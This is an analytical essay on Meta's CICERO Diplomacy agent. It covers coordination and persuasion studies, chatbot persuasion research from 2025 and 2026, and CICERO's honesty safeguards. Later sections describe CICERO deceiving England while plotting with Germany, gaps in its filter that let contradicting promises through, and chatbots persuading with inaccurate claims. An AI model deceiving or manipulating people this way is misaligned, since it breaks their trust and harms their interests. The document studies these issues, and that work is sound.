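Support orders are a natural measure of coordination in Diplomacy, since supporting another player's move does nothing unless that player makes the move. Bakhtin and colleagues counted them in the 40 league games. They compared the orders CICERO played with those it would have given at the start of the turn, before any messages, and with those Diplodocus would have given in the same positions. They also counted the human players' support orders.

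| Average per game | Supports given to other players | Supports given to other players' moves | Supports that changed the outcome | Coordinated supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO, after talking | 6.875 | 4.075 | 1.475 | 2.600 |
| CICERO, before talking | 5.775 | 3.550 | 1.100 | 2.075 |
| Diplodocus | 7.375 | 3.625 | 0.975 | 1.575 |
| Human players | 6.921 | 4.800 | 1.721 | 3.514 |

A support is coordinated if the other player ordered the move it supports. The last two columns count both the supports CICERO gave and those it received.

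Conversation raised CICERO's coordinated supports by a quarter, from 2.075 a game in its opening plans to 2.600. That closed a little over a third of the gap to the human average of 3.514. The raw number of supports is a poor guide to cooperation, because Diplodocus would have offered more support than anyone else, but much less of it would have matched what people were doing.

The gain is small in absolute terms, at 21 extra coordinated supports over 40 games (104 instead of 83), and Bakhtin and colleagues give no margin of error. The comparison also doesn't establish what caused the gain, because it varies only CICERO's orders and keeps the orders the human players chose after talking. Some of the improvement may come from people accepting CICERO's proposals, and some from CICERO learning what they already planned to do and adapting to it. Both are coordination, but only the first would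 show that CICERO could start a joint plan.

Matching orders on one turn also do not show that both players did better in the end. A player might receive two useful supports from CICERO and then lose a home centre to it. The support counts don't measure final results, so a test of Meta's claim should compare how CICERO's allies finished with how similar players who allied with someone else finished.

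The simulated games give a little more support to the view that silence is a disadvantage. Diplodocus, which was strong against humans in games without talking, scored only 11.3% against six of the talking imitation agents. However, those agents were susceptible to frequent messages, which probably exaggerates the disadvantage.

The league's evidence about cooperation is also limited because players weren't told about the bot. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that they kept it secret partly because people treat machines differently. After an earlier no-press experiment, several players had said that they tried to identify the agent in order to attack it. Hiding CICERO was a sensible way to measure its skill on equal terms, but it means the league shows how well CICERO worked with people who thought it was a person. Users of the assistants that Meta had in mind would presumably know they were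 talking to a machine. Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran games with players who did know.

### Cooperation in a game where someone has to lose

Critics can accept all this and still object that Diplomacy is the wrong game for studying cooperation, because it is constant-sum and a successful alliance cannot make all the players better off.

Suppose four players remain, with 12, 10, 7 and 5 centres. The two leaders form an alliance and take four centres from the third player, which leaves 14, 12, 3 and 5. Under the sum-of-squares rule, the scores change as follows:

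| | Centres before | Score before | Centres after | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ally | 12 | 45.3% | 14 | 52.4% | +7.1 |
| Second ally | 10 | 31.4% | 12 | 38.5% | +7.1 |
| Victim | 7 | 15.4% | 3 | 2.4% | −13.0 |
| Bystander | 5 | 7.9% | 5 | 6.7% | −1.2 |

Together, the allies gain about 14 points, exactly what the other two lose. The bystander keeps all five of its centres but still loses points, because the leaders' larger holdings shrink everyone else's share.

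Bakhtin and colleagues print an exchange from one test game as an example of good negotiation. CICERO plays France and wants to keep Tunis, which Turkey is demanding. CICERO tells Turkey that Serbia and Rome are better targets and, when Turkey calls them impossible, gives the fleet moves that would work. Turkey agrees that these are good ideas. CICERO ends by arguing that Austria will then collapse.

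The reply, which follows from Dafoe and colleagues' account of mixed motives, is that cooperation always takes place within some group. France and Turkey had a joint problem and found an answer that suited both. Political parties that form a coalition do the same, although the number of seats is fixed. This takes real skill in working out what a partner can do, finding an exchange and explaining it clearly, and none of these skills depends on having a victim.

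Diplomacy provides evidence that CICERO can cooperate when it benefits from doing so, but very little evidence about whether an agent built this way would seek a better result for everyone. An agent trained on a constant-sum score never encounters a position in which all players could gain, so it has no chance to learn to look for one. CICERO also chooses what to propose by a rule that counts the partner's benefit only to the extent that it makes the partner's move more likely.

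*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) changes the rules to address this problem. It treats cooperative capabilities as skills that help agents achieve shared goals, and says the field should aim for high welfare for everyone involved. In its variant of Diplomacy, players earn points each year for supply centres they do not use to maintain an army or fleet, and try to collect as many points as possible before the game ends.

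The total number of points is no longer fixed. If the seven players hold all 34 centres and keep one unit per centre, nobody earns anything. If each player keeps only one unit, together they earn 27 points a year. Disarming earns the group more, but a player who disarms while the neighbours stay armed risks being attacked, so trust is still a problem.

The experiments used language models that received instructions but no special training for the game. The best reached high total welfare, but other agents could exploit them. High welfare among trusting players is not enough, because a good cooperator must also cope with a partner who takes advantage. CICERO had some of that ability. When it was playing France and England offered peace on condition that it abandon two provinces, it kept its armies where they were. But CICERO had no experience of a game in which peace itself earns points, and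 its value function would need retraining for one because it estimates shares of a fixed total.

### Promises that nothing enforces

Two neighbours in Diplomacy often face something like the prisoner's dilemma. Both would like to move their armies away from the shared border and use them elsewhere, but each would gain even more if the other withdrew alone. CICERO can promise to withdraw, but it cannot bind itself to keep the promise.

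Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, took the opposite approach and built agents that negotiate through formal protocols instead of English. In the first experiments, agents had to keep any agreement they made. Bachrach and Kramár (2022) describe the work in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, which appeared two weeks after Meta's announcement, on the same day as the team's paper in *Nature Communications*.

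The agents look for good agreements by simulating how the next turn might go under each possible deal. They then choose among the deals with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule from game theory. For two agents $i$ and $j$, it selects the deal that maximises

$$(u_i - d_i)(u_j - d_j)$$

where $u$ is what an agent expects to get under the deal and $d$ is what it expects without one. Suppose one deal would gain the first agent 8 points and the second 1, while another would gain them 5 and 4. The products are 8 and 20, so the rule picks the second deal. If CICERO were the first agent and thought its partner about equally likely to go along with either, it would propose the first. The Nash rule makes the partner's gain part of what the agent is looking for, which CICERO's rule does not.

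Agents that could make such agreements did significantly better than otherwise similar agents that could not communicate. The team then let agents break their agreements, as the rules of Diplomacy allow, which gave an advantage to agents that abandoned deals when it suited them. To counter this, the researchers built agents that punish partners that break agreements. According to Nature Asia, this readiness to punish sharply reduced the advantage of breaking agreements and helped keep communication mostly truthful, even where conditions at first favoured breaking them.

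So an agent can have a working substitute for enforcement by a court or referee. But all the players in these experiments were programs exchanging formal offers whose meaning nobody could dispute. Much of human negotiation consists of vague assurances, and it can be hard to tell whether someone has broken one. CICERO negotiated with people in their own language, but it lacked the DeepMind agents' means of commitment.

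In CICERO's defence, its human opponents had no binding contracts either. They relied on having to deal with one another turn after turn, so that someone who lied in 1902 might need help in 1904. Dafoe and colleagues list repeated dealing and reputation among the ways to support commitment. Because the league was anonymous, players could not carry reputations from one game to the next. That left only dealings within a game, which ended in 1908 at the latest. People could punish CICERO within a game for breaking a promise, but its planner could not account for that punishment when deciding whether to keep one.

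### CICERO against the four headings

**Understanding** was CICERO's strongest area. Dafoe and colleagues divide it into understanding the world, other agents' behaviour, their preferences, and their beliefs about one another. CICERO had an exact simulator of the game world and used piKL to forecast behaviour, and its results against people suggest that the forecasts were useful. The game hardly tested its understanding of preferences, since the planner assumes that every player wants a larger share of the score and that players differ only in how closely they follow habit. Outside a game, finding out what the other side wants often takes most of the effort, and people may misstate it or not know it themselves. CICERO tracks beliefs by recording who has heard which conversation. It has no separate test for deceptive messages and relies on checking whether a promised move would benefit the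 player who promised it.

CICERO made a clear advance in the part of communication that the agenda calls common ground, the shared background that lets a listener interpret a message. CICERO and its opponents exchanged an average of 292 messages a game about precise and changing plans, and no message during play indicated that anyone thought they were talking to a machine. Earlier negotiating agents mostly handled a single partner, short conversations or a fixed set of signals. The agenda also covers how agents can communicate honestly when they have a reason to mislead, and whether machines should declare what they are. The league could not provide evidence on the second question because the team had decided to keep CICERO's identity secret.

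CICERO contributed nothing to the problem of commitment. It had no way to bind itself to an agreement and no policy of punishing partners who broke their word. The people it played with had only their own judgement to protect them.

CICERO only partly addresses institutions, which in the agenda's sense include informal conventions as well as laws and contracts. It differs from DORA in that it stays within human conventions, but it learned those conventions from records of past games, and training kept it close to them. Dafoe and colleagues think it is harder to move a group to a new and better arrangement than to sustain an existing one, because the parties have no experience showing that the new one will work. Because CICERO discards moves people seldom make, it is poorly suited to suggesting such a change.

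The agenda also helps to explain why CICERO is further than it seems from the assistants Meta hoped to build. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish cooperation between parties with their own interests from the relationship between a person and a machine that works for them. Diplomacy involves the first kind of cooperation, and CICERO played it for itself. An assistant that teaches its user a new skill is the second kind, and it should have no competing interest. CICERO's command of language and its ability to anticipate people would be useful there, but its method of choosing what to propose would not. A teacher has to judge a message by what the student will be able to do later, while CICERO judges it by the moves both sides will make this turn.

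## Persuasion: how much CICERO's talk changed what people did

In the league games, conversation brought CICERO's orders closer to those of the people it was working with. But that comparison kept the human players' orders fixed, so it can't show whether CICERO changed what anyone else did. Showing that requires a record of what players meant to do before CICERO wrote to them, which Wongkamjan and colleagues collected in 2024. Their results make CICERO's conversation look less impressive than its league ranking did.

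### What counts as persuasion

Persuasion means using words to get someone to do or believe something they otherwise would not have. Suppose England wants Germany to send an army against Russia. England is informing Germany if it tells it that Russia has been proposing an attack on Berlin and leaves Germany to decide what to do. It is bargaining if it offers support elsewhere in return, which changes what Germany gains from the move. It is persuading if it argues that Russia is Germany's weakest neighbour and Germany changes its plan as a result. Persuasion becomes manipulation when it exploits someone's mistakes or hides what they are really agreeing to, for instance if England hides that it wants the army out of the way so that it can invade Germany.

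Real conversations mix these. In the exchange over Tunis, CICERO opens with a bargain, offering to work with Turkey in exchange for keeping Tunis for now, and Turkey refuses. CICERO then wins Turkey over by suggesting a pair of fleet moves, information that Turkey can check on the board.

Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that CICERO changed the other player's mind by proposing mutually beneficial moves. The conversation supports this, but the other player, who controlled Turkey, was a co-author in a test game and could have agreed in a message without ordering the move. Whether the advice was good for Turkey also depends on what happened next.

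Meta's team warns in its supplement that a conversational agent may learn to nudge people towards its own objective, and that the same technique could be used to teach someone a skill or cheat them out of money.

### How CICERO aims its messages

CICERO's design aims at influence when it chooses a move to propose and again when it chooses among draft messages.

CICERO uses two forecasts to choose which move to propose to a partner. piKL estimates how likely the partner is to make each move, and a separate imitation model estimates how likely a person would be to bring up each move at this point in the conversation. CICERO considers only moves that both forecasts rate at least a tenth as likely as their top move. Of these, it proposes the one that gives CICERO the highest expected score, assuming CICERO carries out its own planned move. If no move qualifies, it proposes the one that the imitation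 model rates most likely.

Suppose CICERO is writing to Germany, and both forecasts give a 50% chance that Germany stays put, 30% that it attacks Russia and 4% that it attacks England. CICERO's expected score is 16% if Germany stays put, 18% if it attacks Russia and 25% if it attacks England. The attack on England would help CICERO most, but its probability is below the 5% cut-off, so CICERO proposes the attack on Russia.

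This leaves some room for real suggestions. piKL's forecast allows for players who mostly pursue their own score, so a move that would serve Germany well can pass even if Germany hasn't thought of it. But the rule doesn't estimate how hard Germany would be to convince. Moves with a 30% and a 50% chance of being played count equally once they pass, and CICERO never tries to talk anyone into a move it considers very unlikely.

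The value-based filter mainly stops CICERO from sending messages that would hurt its own position. The dialogue model bases its messages on CICERO's real plans, so a draft may reveal an attack to its victim. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to announcing that you are about to play rock in rock-paper-scissors.

CICERO samples eight drafts. It adds each one to the conversation in turn, asks the imitation policy how the recipient would now be likely to move, and reruns piKL for the two players. The value of a draft $m$ is then

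$$V(m) = \sum_{a} \pi_j(a \mid m)\, u_i(a_i, a)$$

where $\pi_j(a \mid m)$ is the predicted probability that recipient $j$ makes move $a$ after reading the draft, and $u_i(a_i, a)$ is CICERO's expected score if it plays its planned move $a_i$ against that.

Suppose CICERO plans an attack that is worth 0.20 if the recipient leaves the province undefended and 0.14 if the recipient defends it. A draft message that mentions the attack makes a defence 90% likely, so its value is $0.1 \times 0.20 + 0.9 \times 0.14 = 0.146$. A draft about something else leaves the chance of a defence at 40%, so its value is 0.176.

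The filter acts only when the best and worst drafts differ by at least 0.7 percentage points of the final score or by a factor of at least 1.1. The team set these thresholds so that the filter would act about 15% of the time. When it does, it drops the worst three drafts, and CICERO chooses at random among the rest. If the drafts rank from 1 (worst) to 8 (best), this raises the average rank of the chosen draft from 4.5 to 6. Always sending the best draft would have a much stronger effect, but the team wanted to prevent the largest blunders without restricting the dialogue too much.

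Experts compared drafts the filter accepted with drafts it rejected in 127 situations. When they had a preference, they chose the accepted draft 62% of the time. That is better than chance, but the experts' preferences don't show whether recipients reacted as the filter predicted.

CICERO also never learned from its own successes and failures at persuasion. Its dialogue model learned by imitating human messages, and the self-play in which CICERO learned from results involved no messages. The design favours messages that should help CICERO, but it predicts human reactions with a model that was not trained on reactions to CICERO.

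### Talking to other programs

The simulated games by Bakhtin and colleagues show how misleading a measure of persuasion can be when the listeners are programs. The table below compares the earlier results with those of silent and talkative versions, where the talkative versions use the setting that sends about four times as many messages.

| The single agent | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six CICEROs |
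|---|---|---|
| Imitation agent, silent | 1.1% | not tested |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Imitation agent, talkative | 23.6% | 4.8% |
| CICERO, silent | 13.7% | not tested |
| CICERO | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| CICERO, talkative | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| CICERO, talkative, without intents or filters | 52.0% | not tested |

The team found that scores against imitation agents, which grow friendlier towards anyone who writes to them a lot, rose almost perfectly in line with the number of messages. They found no effect from the content of the messages, and even the talkative CICERO scored no worse without its intents and filters.

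Against other CICEROs, talking more raised the score only from 14.3% to 15.7%, an increase about the size of the margin of error. Conversation still had some value in these games, since a CICERO that neither sent messages nor considered the ones it received scored only 10.5%. But that lower score may come from ignoring other players' messages rather than from failing to persuade them.

Neither kind of program is a good stand-in for a person. CICERO used the talkative setting in the league, so if people reward frequent contact even slightly, as the imitation agents do, some of its league score may have come from writing often rather than writing well.

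Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 more games with only CICERO agents. In each game, only three of the seven agents could communicate. These agents used full English in 60 games and sent only messages about game actions in another 60. In the remaining 60, they sent random messages from old games, matched for sender, recipient and year. The team then estimated how much the type of message and the assigned country each contributed to an agent's final number of supply centres.

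A player's country affected their centre count far more than the type of messages did. Playing France added 2.8 centres compared with playing Russia (95% interval 2.0 to 3.6). The best message condition, which allowed only messages about game actions, added 0.2 centres compared with random messages (interval −0.5 to 0.9). Allowing full English did no better than this condition.

This is good evidence that CICERO gains little from what it says to other CICEROs, but weaker evidence about conversation in general. Each talker had only two others to talk to, instead of the usual six. Random messages also set a high baseline, because a randomly chosen real message from England to Germany in 1903 may still contain a sensible proposal. The simulations had already shown that CICERO is hard to influence, so a persuasive agent might gain just as little in these games.

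### Two dozen games with people

For the human games, Wongkamjan and colleagues recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each of the 24 games had two to four people, and CICERO played the other countries, for a total of 69 human seats and 99 CICERO seats. The players knew beforehand that they would face a bot, but not which countries it controlled. Games usually lasted 14 movement turns of up to ten minutes each.

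Before each round of talks, the players entered the orders they planned to give, and the team logged the intents CICERO had computed. The players also marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, marked each one they received as true or false, and guessed which opponents were bots. CICERO sent 20,270 messages, about 205 per seat, and the humans sent 7,395, about 107 per seat.

To compare messages with orders, the team used abstract meaning representation, a notation that reduces a sentence to who does what to whom. Annotators translated 8,878 utterances from earlier games into this notation, and the team trained a parser on them to extract moves from new messages. The parser's agreement with human annotation rose from 22.8 to 66.6 out of 100, which still leaves many errors.

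The team could then apply its definition of persuasion to each message. With $a$ as the suggested move and $A$ as a set of orders, persuasion of player $j$ requires

$$a \in A^{j}_{\text{final}} \quad \text{and} \quad a \notin A^{j}_{\text{intent}}$$

Humans and CICERO both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages. Their success rates were as follows:

| Sender | Attempts that persuaded a human | Attempts that persuaded CICERO |
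|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| CICERO | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People were therefore about twice as good as CICERO at persuading other people. This is the most direct evidence available of how persuasive CICERO was, and it counts against both Meta's claims about its negotiating skill and critics' fear that it had unusual power over people.

The detector behind these figures works fairly well. When the team checked a sample of about 4,800 messages, 81% of the cases of persuasion the detector flagged were real (precision), and it found 72% of the real cases (recall). It looks back only one message, so it misses persuasion that builds up over a long discussion. If people persuade this way more often than CICERO does, the true gap could be wider.

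Other features of the test probably work against CICERO. A suggestion doesn't count as persuasion if the recipient already planned to follow it, and CICERO's proposal rule favours moves that the recipient is likely to make anyway. Some of its apparent failures may be proposals that the other player already intended to carry out. These could still help the two coordinate, since each would know what the other was doing.

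Players who suspect they are dealing with a bot may also refuse suggestions they would accept from a person. CICERO has no policy of treating bots and humans differently. It accepted 8.6% of suggestions from humans and 7.0% of those from other CICEROs (right-hand column of the table), a much smaller gap than the one among human recipients. This fits the idea that people were reacting partly to who was writing, but it could also mean that CICERO is bad at telling a good argument from a poor one.

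Throughout the game, the players recorded their guesses about whether each opponent was human, so these guesses could be compared with how often CICERO persuaded them. If it persuaded people more often when they thought it was human, the low overall rate would reflect disclosure more than CICERO's messages.

A rate per message also understates CICERO's total influence, because a sender with a low success rate can still change many moves by writing often. CICERO sent 6,960 messages to humans, and humans sent each other 2,276. If 8% of each were attempts to persuade, CICERO persuaded a human roughly 60 times over the 24 games, and humans persuaded one another roughly 40 times. These totals don't show that CICERO was the better persuader, because it had more seats and more human recipients per sender.

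The team did not compare the results of moves that players changed at CICERO's suggestion with the results of their original plans. This evidence therefore does not show whether the persuaded players were better or worse off, which matters for the charge of manipulation.

### Lies, broken commitments and spotting the bot

The players marked 318 of their own messages as lies, 273 to CICERO and 45 to other humans. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6%, but they divide both numbers by all the messages that humans sent. Dividing by the messages sent to each kind of recipient gives 5.3% for CICERO and 2.0% for humans. By this measure, people lied to CICERO more than twice as often as to humans, rather than the six times implied by the reported percentages. The team thinks people lied more to CICERO because they believed it does not hold grudges.

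People also trusted CICERO less, marking 14.4% of its messages to them as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans. But players were very bad at detecting lies. Of the 162 messages between humans that they suspected of being lies, only five were among the 45 that the senders had marked as lies.

Broken commitments, where a player's orders leave out a move it had promised, point the other way:

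| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 35 of 2,276 | 1.5% |
| Human to CICERO | 63 of 5,151 | 1.2% |
| CICERO to human | 53 of 6,960 | 0.76% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 77 of 13,319 | 0.57% |

CICERO broke its word to humans about half as often per message as humans did to one another, while humans suspected it of lying twice as often. But the detector used to count broken promises is much weaker than the one for persuasion. Its precision is 0.51 and its recall 0.71, so about half of what it flags is not a broken promise, and the recall estimate rests on 28 messages that experts identified as deceptive. It also covers only promises about specific moves, so it misses a player who promises an alliance in general terms and then attacks. The figures make it unlikely that CICERO broke explicit promises much more often than people did, but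 they are too imprecise to show which did so more often.

Jonathan May, a co-author of the study, is harsher about CICERO's messages in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (Lee, 2024), a University of Southern California article. He calls them "garbage" and says they do not reflect what CICERO is doing. The low rate of broken commitments gives little support to the second point, at least where CICERO named a specific move. The 8.6% success rate of human suggestions is more consistent with his view that CICERO does not react much to what others tell it.

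Players' answers to a survey, with 42 responses per question, fall between these views. About 52% disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, while 31% disagreed that they had been able to do so with other players. About 52% also disagreed that they had enjoyed talking with the AIs. CICERO was a less satisfying partner than a human, but more than a quarter of respondents said they could make plans with it.

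The study also concludes that people can reliably identify CICERO. Their average F-score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, rose from 0.58 after the first movement turn to 0.81 at the end of the game. Even people playing CICERO for the first time reached 0.77.

These numbers overstate how well players recognised CICERO, because most of their opponents were bots. In a game with three humans, each human faces four CICEROs and two people. A player who labels all six as bots gets a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1, for an F-score of 0.80. The final average is no better. The rise during the game may mean that players learned to recognise CICERO, or that they became more willing to call anyone a bot. In the survey, only 29% agreed that they could identify all the AIs.

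### How much the victories prove

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, which Wongkamjan and colleagues take as strong evidence of superhuman strategy. But CICERO held 99 of the 168 seats (59%), so a CICERO would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance.

CICERO clearly played better than these opponents, though by less than "20 out of 24" suggests. If every seat were equally likely to win, the chance of CICERO winning at least 20 games would be about 1%. Each CICERO seat won about 20% of the time, while each human seat won at most 6%.

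The results by country fit the view that CICERO's advantage came mainly from its moves. As Austria, CICERO averaged 7.9 centres and humans averaged 1.0. As Italy, which the team describes as needing careful coordination of fleets and armies, CICERO averaged 4.1 and humans 3.9. The samples are small, with as few as five human games for England, so one or two games with a weak human player could shift an average a lot.

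The study concludes that CICERO relies on strategy rather than communication, because it won often but persuaded players little. That is probably right, but the games with people do not separate the two effects, since CICERO could speak full English in all of them. Its language varied only in games between bots. An experiment could separate the effects by letting CICERO talk freely in some games with people and restricting its messages in others. The team described a follow-up of this kind, with five to ten games in which CICERO could send only information about moves. So few games could reveal a large drop in CICERO's results but would easily miss a moderate one.

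### AI persuasion in 2025 and 2026

Evidence that AI can persuade people has become much stronger since CICERO, but it comes from chatbots and from a different kind of task. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues, according to *How do AI models persuade?* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports nearly 77,000 participants and 91,000 conversations. Model size was not the main driver of persuasion in the study, and extra training could make small, widely available models as persuasive as very large ones.

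Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with people who are good at persuading, in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or a chatbot, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something neutral.

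Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people by 8.3 points compared with the control group. The chatbots moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. The chatbots also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Even after coaching that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, debaters trailed it by 4.1 points.

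The advantage seems to come mostly from speed and volume. The chatbots wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the team limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted the size of the effect. Inaccurate claims could still persuade, and participants were poor at noticing them.

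Sending more messages also helped in CICERO's simulated games. But the imitation agents in those games responded to frequent friendly contact regardless of content, while Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words.

The persuasion also affected donations of real money, at least for a while. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the control group, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. A follow-up in September 2026 found that most of the effects had faded. Among participants who answered again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on a new donation decision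 had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

These results do not overturn the finding that CICERO was a weak persuader, because the percentage of attempts that change a move and a shift on an opinion scale are different measures. A Diplomacy player who agrees may also lose a province to the player giving the advice, whereas someone discussing a policy with a stranger loses nothing by agreeing. Hackenburg and colleagues note that, in earlier research, labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. People may therefore not discount what machines tell them in general, but they have a better reason to in Diplomacy, where the machine is their opponent.

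There is also no evidence that the newer systems' persuasiveness derives from CICERO. The experiments used general-purpose chatbots from several companies, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. The team instructed them to provide a lot of information when discussing policy and, when asking for donations, to explain concretely what a gift would achieve. The chatbots had no list of moves the listener could make, no game score and no separate module to predict the effect of each draft. Like CICERO's dialogue model, they began as general language models, but they beat expert persuaders without the planning that made CICERO distinctive.

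## Honesty: what CICERO was built to say and what it said

Meta also relied on CICERO's planning to keep it honest. The dialogue model writes each message to fit the moves CICERO currently plans to make, so in principle CICERO tells people what it is about to do. This prevents some kinds of dishonesty much better than others.

Austria lies if it promises to support Italy's move into Bulgaria while already planning something else. If it plans to give the support but then accepts a better offer from Turkey, it has broken a sincere promise. Austria can mislead by silence, for instance by discussing Bulgaria without mentioning that it is about to attack Venice. It can also invent a fact, such as a Russian threat it has no evidence of.

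Italy might lose a province in either case, but lies and broken promises have different remedies. Making messages match current plans prevents lies. Keeping promises also requires later plans to match earlier messages, which is much harder for an agent built to win.

### How the design discourages lies

Bakhtin and colleagues condition every message on the move CICERO intends for the current turn, which they say "maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate". The planner chooses which move to propose to the other player but has no step for choosing a false claim about CICERO's own move.

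This only works if the dialogue model has learned which words go with which plans, and that is hard to learn from human games because people lie. Suppose a player promises support and then attacks. If the training data paired the promise with the attack, the model would learn to write friendly promises when CICERO was planning to attack. The team therefore labelled messages with inferred moves instead of the final orders. Another model inferred those moves, and the team removed the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive from its training data so that it wouldn't learn to predict lies.

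They found these turns with a "lie score", based on the idea that people who have just been deceived tend to complain:

$$L(s_t, D_t) = \max_{i,j} \sum_{m \in M} P_{i \to j}(m \mid s_{t+1}, D_t)$$

$D_t$ is the conversation during turn $t$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the game at the start of the next turn, when everyone has seen the orders. $M$ is a set of complaints such as "you lied to me last turn". $P_{i \to j}$ is the probability, according to a dialogue model, that player $i$ would send complaint $m$ to player $j$ at that point. The score is found by adding up these probabilities over all the complaints in $M$ for each pair of players, then taking the highest total among the pairs.

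Suppose Austria promised support and gave it. The model might assign a probability of 1 in 100,000 to Italy opening the next turn with one of the complaints. If Austria attacked instead, the probability might be 1 in 500. Both numbers are small because Italy could write so many other things, but only the ranking of turns matters.

The score measures grounds for complaint, which is not quite the same as lying. An honest change of plan can produce the same complaint as a lie, and a lie the victim never notices may produce none. Still, using the score to remove suspicious turns raised the share of correct labels on the 194 hand-labelled messages from 93% to 97%, a gain of about eight messages. The dialogue model learned from the whole archive, including the lies, but its labels were meant to reflect what each message said rather than what its sender later did.

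### What the safeguards leave open

CICERO recomputes its plan after every message, so it may sincerely promise Italy a move, switch to one that looks better after talking to Turkey, and never tell Italy. The model that decides when CICERO should write takes the conversation and the board as input, but not the intents, so a change of plan does not by itself trigger a message. Bakhtin and colleagues added a rule that CICERO tries to contact a player if its plan at the start of the turn involves supporting that player, receiving their support or attacking a common opponent. After the first two years of a game, this rule applied to at least one player on 65.5% of turns. They describe no similar rule for telling a player that CICERO has dropped a plan.

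The setup for the league made contradictions more likely. The machines that handled the six conversations worked independently. To save time, CICERO did not stop writing a message when another player sent one. It could therefore finish a promise to Italy based on a plan that Turkey's latest message had made obsolete.

The intents also contain only moves for CICERO and the person it is writing to, and nothing about third parties, reasons or feelings. The moves for future turns come from imitation, so a promise about next year does not reflect a plan that CICERO has checked. The intents don't cover general goodwill at all, so CICERO can express it whatever it plans to do. To improve CICERO's opening messages, the team inserted examples by expert players into the conversation history so that the dialogue model would copy their style. In one example, Austria tells Germany that it always likes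 to see Germany do well.

Even where an intent covers the subject, the dialogue model sometimes contradicts it. The filter for such contradictions removed 19% of the messages generated in the league games, but it misses some. It removes a message only if the message lowers the predicted probability of CICERO's planned move by more than 0.005. If this is a plain difference in probability, as the description suggests, the filter cannot catch misleading messages about a move that already had a very low predicted probability. For example, if a planned betrayal has a predicted probability of 0.004, no message can lower it by 0.005. A complete set of orders for a large country can easily be that improbable.

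CICERO's honesty is least reliable when it plans to attack the person it is writing to. People seldom announce their attacks, so the dialogue model has few examples of honest messages in that situation. The value-based filter also tends to remove drafts that would help the victim defend. Silence about an attack is reasonable between open enemies, but it is harder to justify if the other player is relying on a promise CICERO made earlier.

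### What Meta claimed

The *Science* paper says that the strategic module made CICERO "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", but it also reports that some messages contradicted CICERO's plans. "Largely honest" is a modest claim, but the paper gives no rate of lies or broken promises to support it.

Meta's public statements were bolder. On its gameplay page, Meta credits CICERO's strength as a player to "its use of honesty". *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes the phrase "fundamentally honest and fundamentally collaborative" from Meta's promotional video. It also quotes team member Mike Lewis, who wrote that CICERO is "designed to never intentionally backstab" and that all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take. He added that it sometimes changes its mind.

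The team gave a similar account in a Reddit Q&A in December 2022. One member, writing as MetaAI_Official, said CICERO does not always follow through on what it has discussed, but "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Goff, the champion on the team, added that it only ever "lied" by accident, because it meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plan later.

Press coverage then dropped the qualifications. Vice's *Meta’s Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* states that CICERO does not lie and that its designers made it "totally honest", which the design cannot justify. Even Lewis's narrower claim that all messages match current plans describes only the team's goal, since the team's own tests found messages that did not.

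### Three cases from the transcripts

The best-known challenge came from Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) in *AI Deception*, a survey that draws on Meta's own game records. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Their definition does not require an AI system to have beliefs or goals, and they ask instead whether people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human.

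They also set two conditions for an honest commitment: it must be honest when made, and later actions must uphold it. They argue that CICERO violated both.

In the most serious case, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England there if anyone invaded. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that England thought it had French support and that they were ready to attack. CICERO won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

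Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They reject the explanation that CICERO changed its mind, because it had planned the attack with Germany before it made the agreement with England.

The order of the messages proves less than they think, because CICERO does not commit to a plan and then carry it out over several conversations. The agreement with Germany remains in the conversation history and influences the forecasts, but each new message can change the plan. Supporting England may have looked best while CICERO was writing to England, and Germany's next message may have reversed that. Each message would then have been sincere when CICERO sent it. *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the dispute, accepts that this is technically possible but calls it an absurd way to think about deception, since people expect an intention to last longer than a few seconds.

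CICERO may also have planned to help Germany throughout, and made a promise to England that contradicted the plan and got past the filter. If so, the promise was a lie by any ordinary standard. The value-based filter could even have made the promise more likely to be sent, since it favours drafts that leave the recipient exposed to CICERO's planned move. The planner's short horizon would not rule out such a deception if it all took place within one turn.

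CICERO's dialogue model could have produced the remark about what England thinks as a likely next line, even if the planner had never devised the plot that the remark suggests. The model takes all six of CICERO's conversations as input, and it was trained on human games full of similar plots.

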